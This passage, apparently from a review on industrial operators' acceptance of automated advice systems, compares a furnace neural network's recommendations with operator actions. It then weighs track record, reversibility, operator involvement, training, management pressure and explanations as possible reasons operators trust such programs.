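The network matched the operators 71% of the time, but a program that always recommended "hold" would have matched them 77% of the time. When the operators changed the coal rate, the network recommended the same change in about 37% of cases and almost never recommended the opposite. Some of the mismatches were delays. The operators sometimes acted before the network recommended a change because they could see the colour and size of the raw material, which the records did not contain.

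The operators made these decisions without seeing the network's recommendations. If a plant installed such a network and its operators ignored it, a simple log could still count them as following 71% of its advice. A fairer measure would be the share of recommended changes that operators make, compared with the share they make unprompted. These operators made about 37% of the recommended changes unprompted. If they made 50% after the network was installed, the advice might account for the additional 13 percentage points.

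Hashimoto and colleagues have since added the network to the guidance system at working furnaces, and report that the network can handle difficult conditions, such as changes in the raw materials. Because it imitates skilled operators, its advice should also seem familiar to them, although the researchers' aim was to improve temperature control. It would probably help newcomers more than skilled operators.

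### What else could explain acceptance

A good track record is the best supported of the possible causes of acceptance. The operators in Ljungberg and Kjellberg's study said they would rely on a program once they had seen it perform well for some time. One reported that his mill had removed a forecasting system because it was inaccurate. The history at Yokkaichi is also consistent with this, but the program there had other advantages, so nobody can tell how much its record contributed.

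Being able to undo a step probably makes it easier to build that record, because it makes people more willing to try a program before they are convinced by it. The Yokkaichi staff said they had no worries because they could always stop the program. They also say they can go back to the present version if the new one they are developing doesn't work.

The evidence that involving operators in the design improves acceptance is weaker. The blast-furnace supplier and the Yokkaichi team both used the staff's knowledge, but neither compared the result with a system designed without the staff's help. In the digester study, operators who had not helped with the design also liked the interactive graph. Perhaps involving operators helps mainly because it produces a more useful tool, which appeals to everyone.

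These studies did not test training properly. The copper and pulp operators did not use the display of past precision after a researcher explained it for a few minutes, but they had not taken a course or practiced with it for months.

Management pressure is the hardest cause to measure, because operators under pressure behave much like operators who are convinced. The Yokkaichi operators were technically able to stop the program, but some telephoned to ask whether they could. They may have wanted advice, or they may have felt they needed permission to stop a prominent project. It had a government subsidy and later won the company president's award. Interviews may not reveal such pressure either. Kernan Freire and colleagues note that factory managers sometimes insist on sitting in when researchers talk to operators, which could affect how openly the operators speak.

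Operators ask for explanations in nearly all these studies, but no evidence from the working plants shows whether explanations made them follow advice more often. The earlier digester system gave explanations and still failed. The Yokkaichi program apparently succeeded without explaining its actions, at a task where operators could watch it all day and take back control at any time.

A plant could separate some of these causes by showing explanations on some days and not on others while keeping the advice the same. Each crew would need to work under both conditions, because shift teams develop their own ways of working, as Ljungberg and Kjellberg found. The plant would also have to record which recommended changes the operators made and how those changes turned out, and promise not to use the record against anyone.
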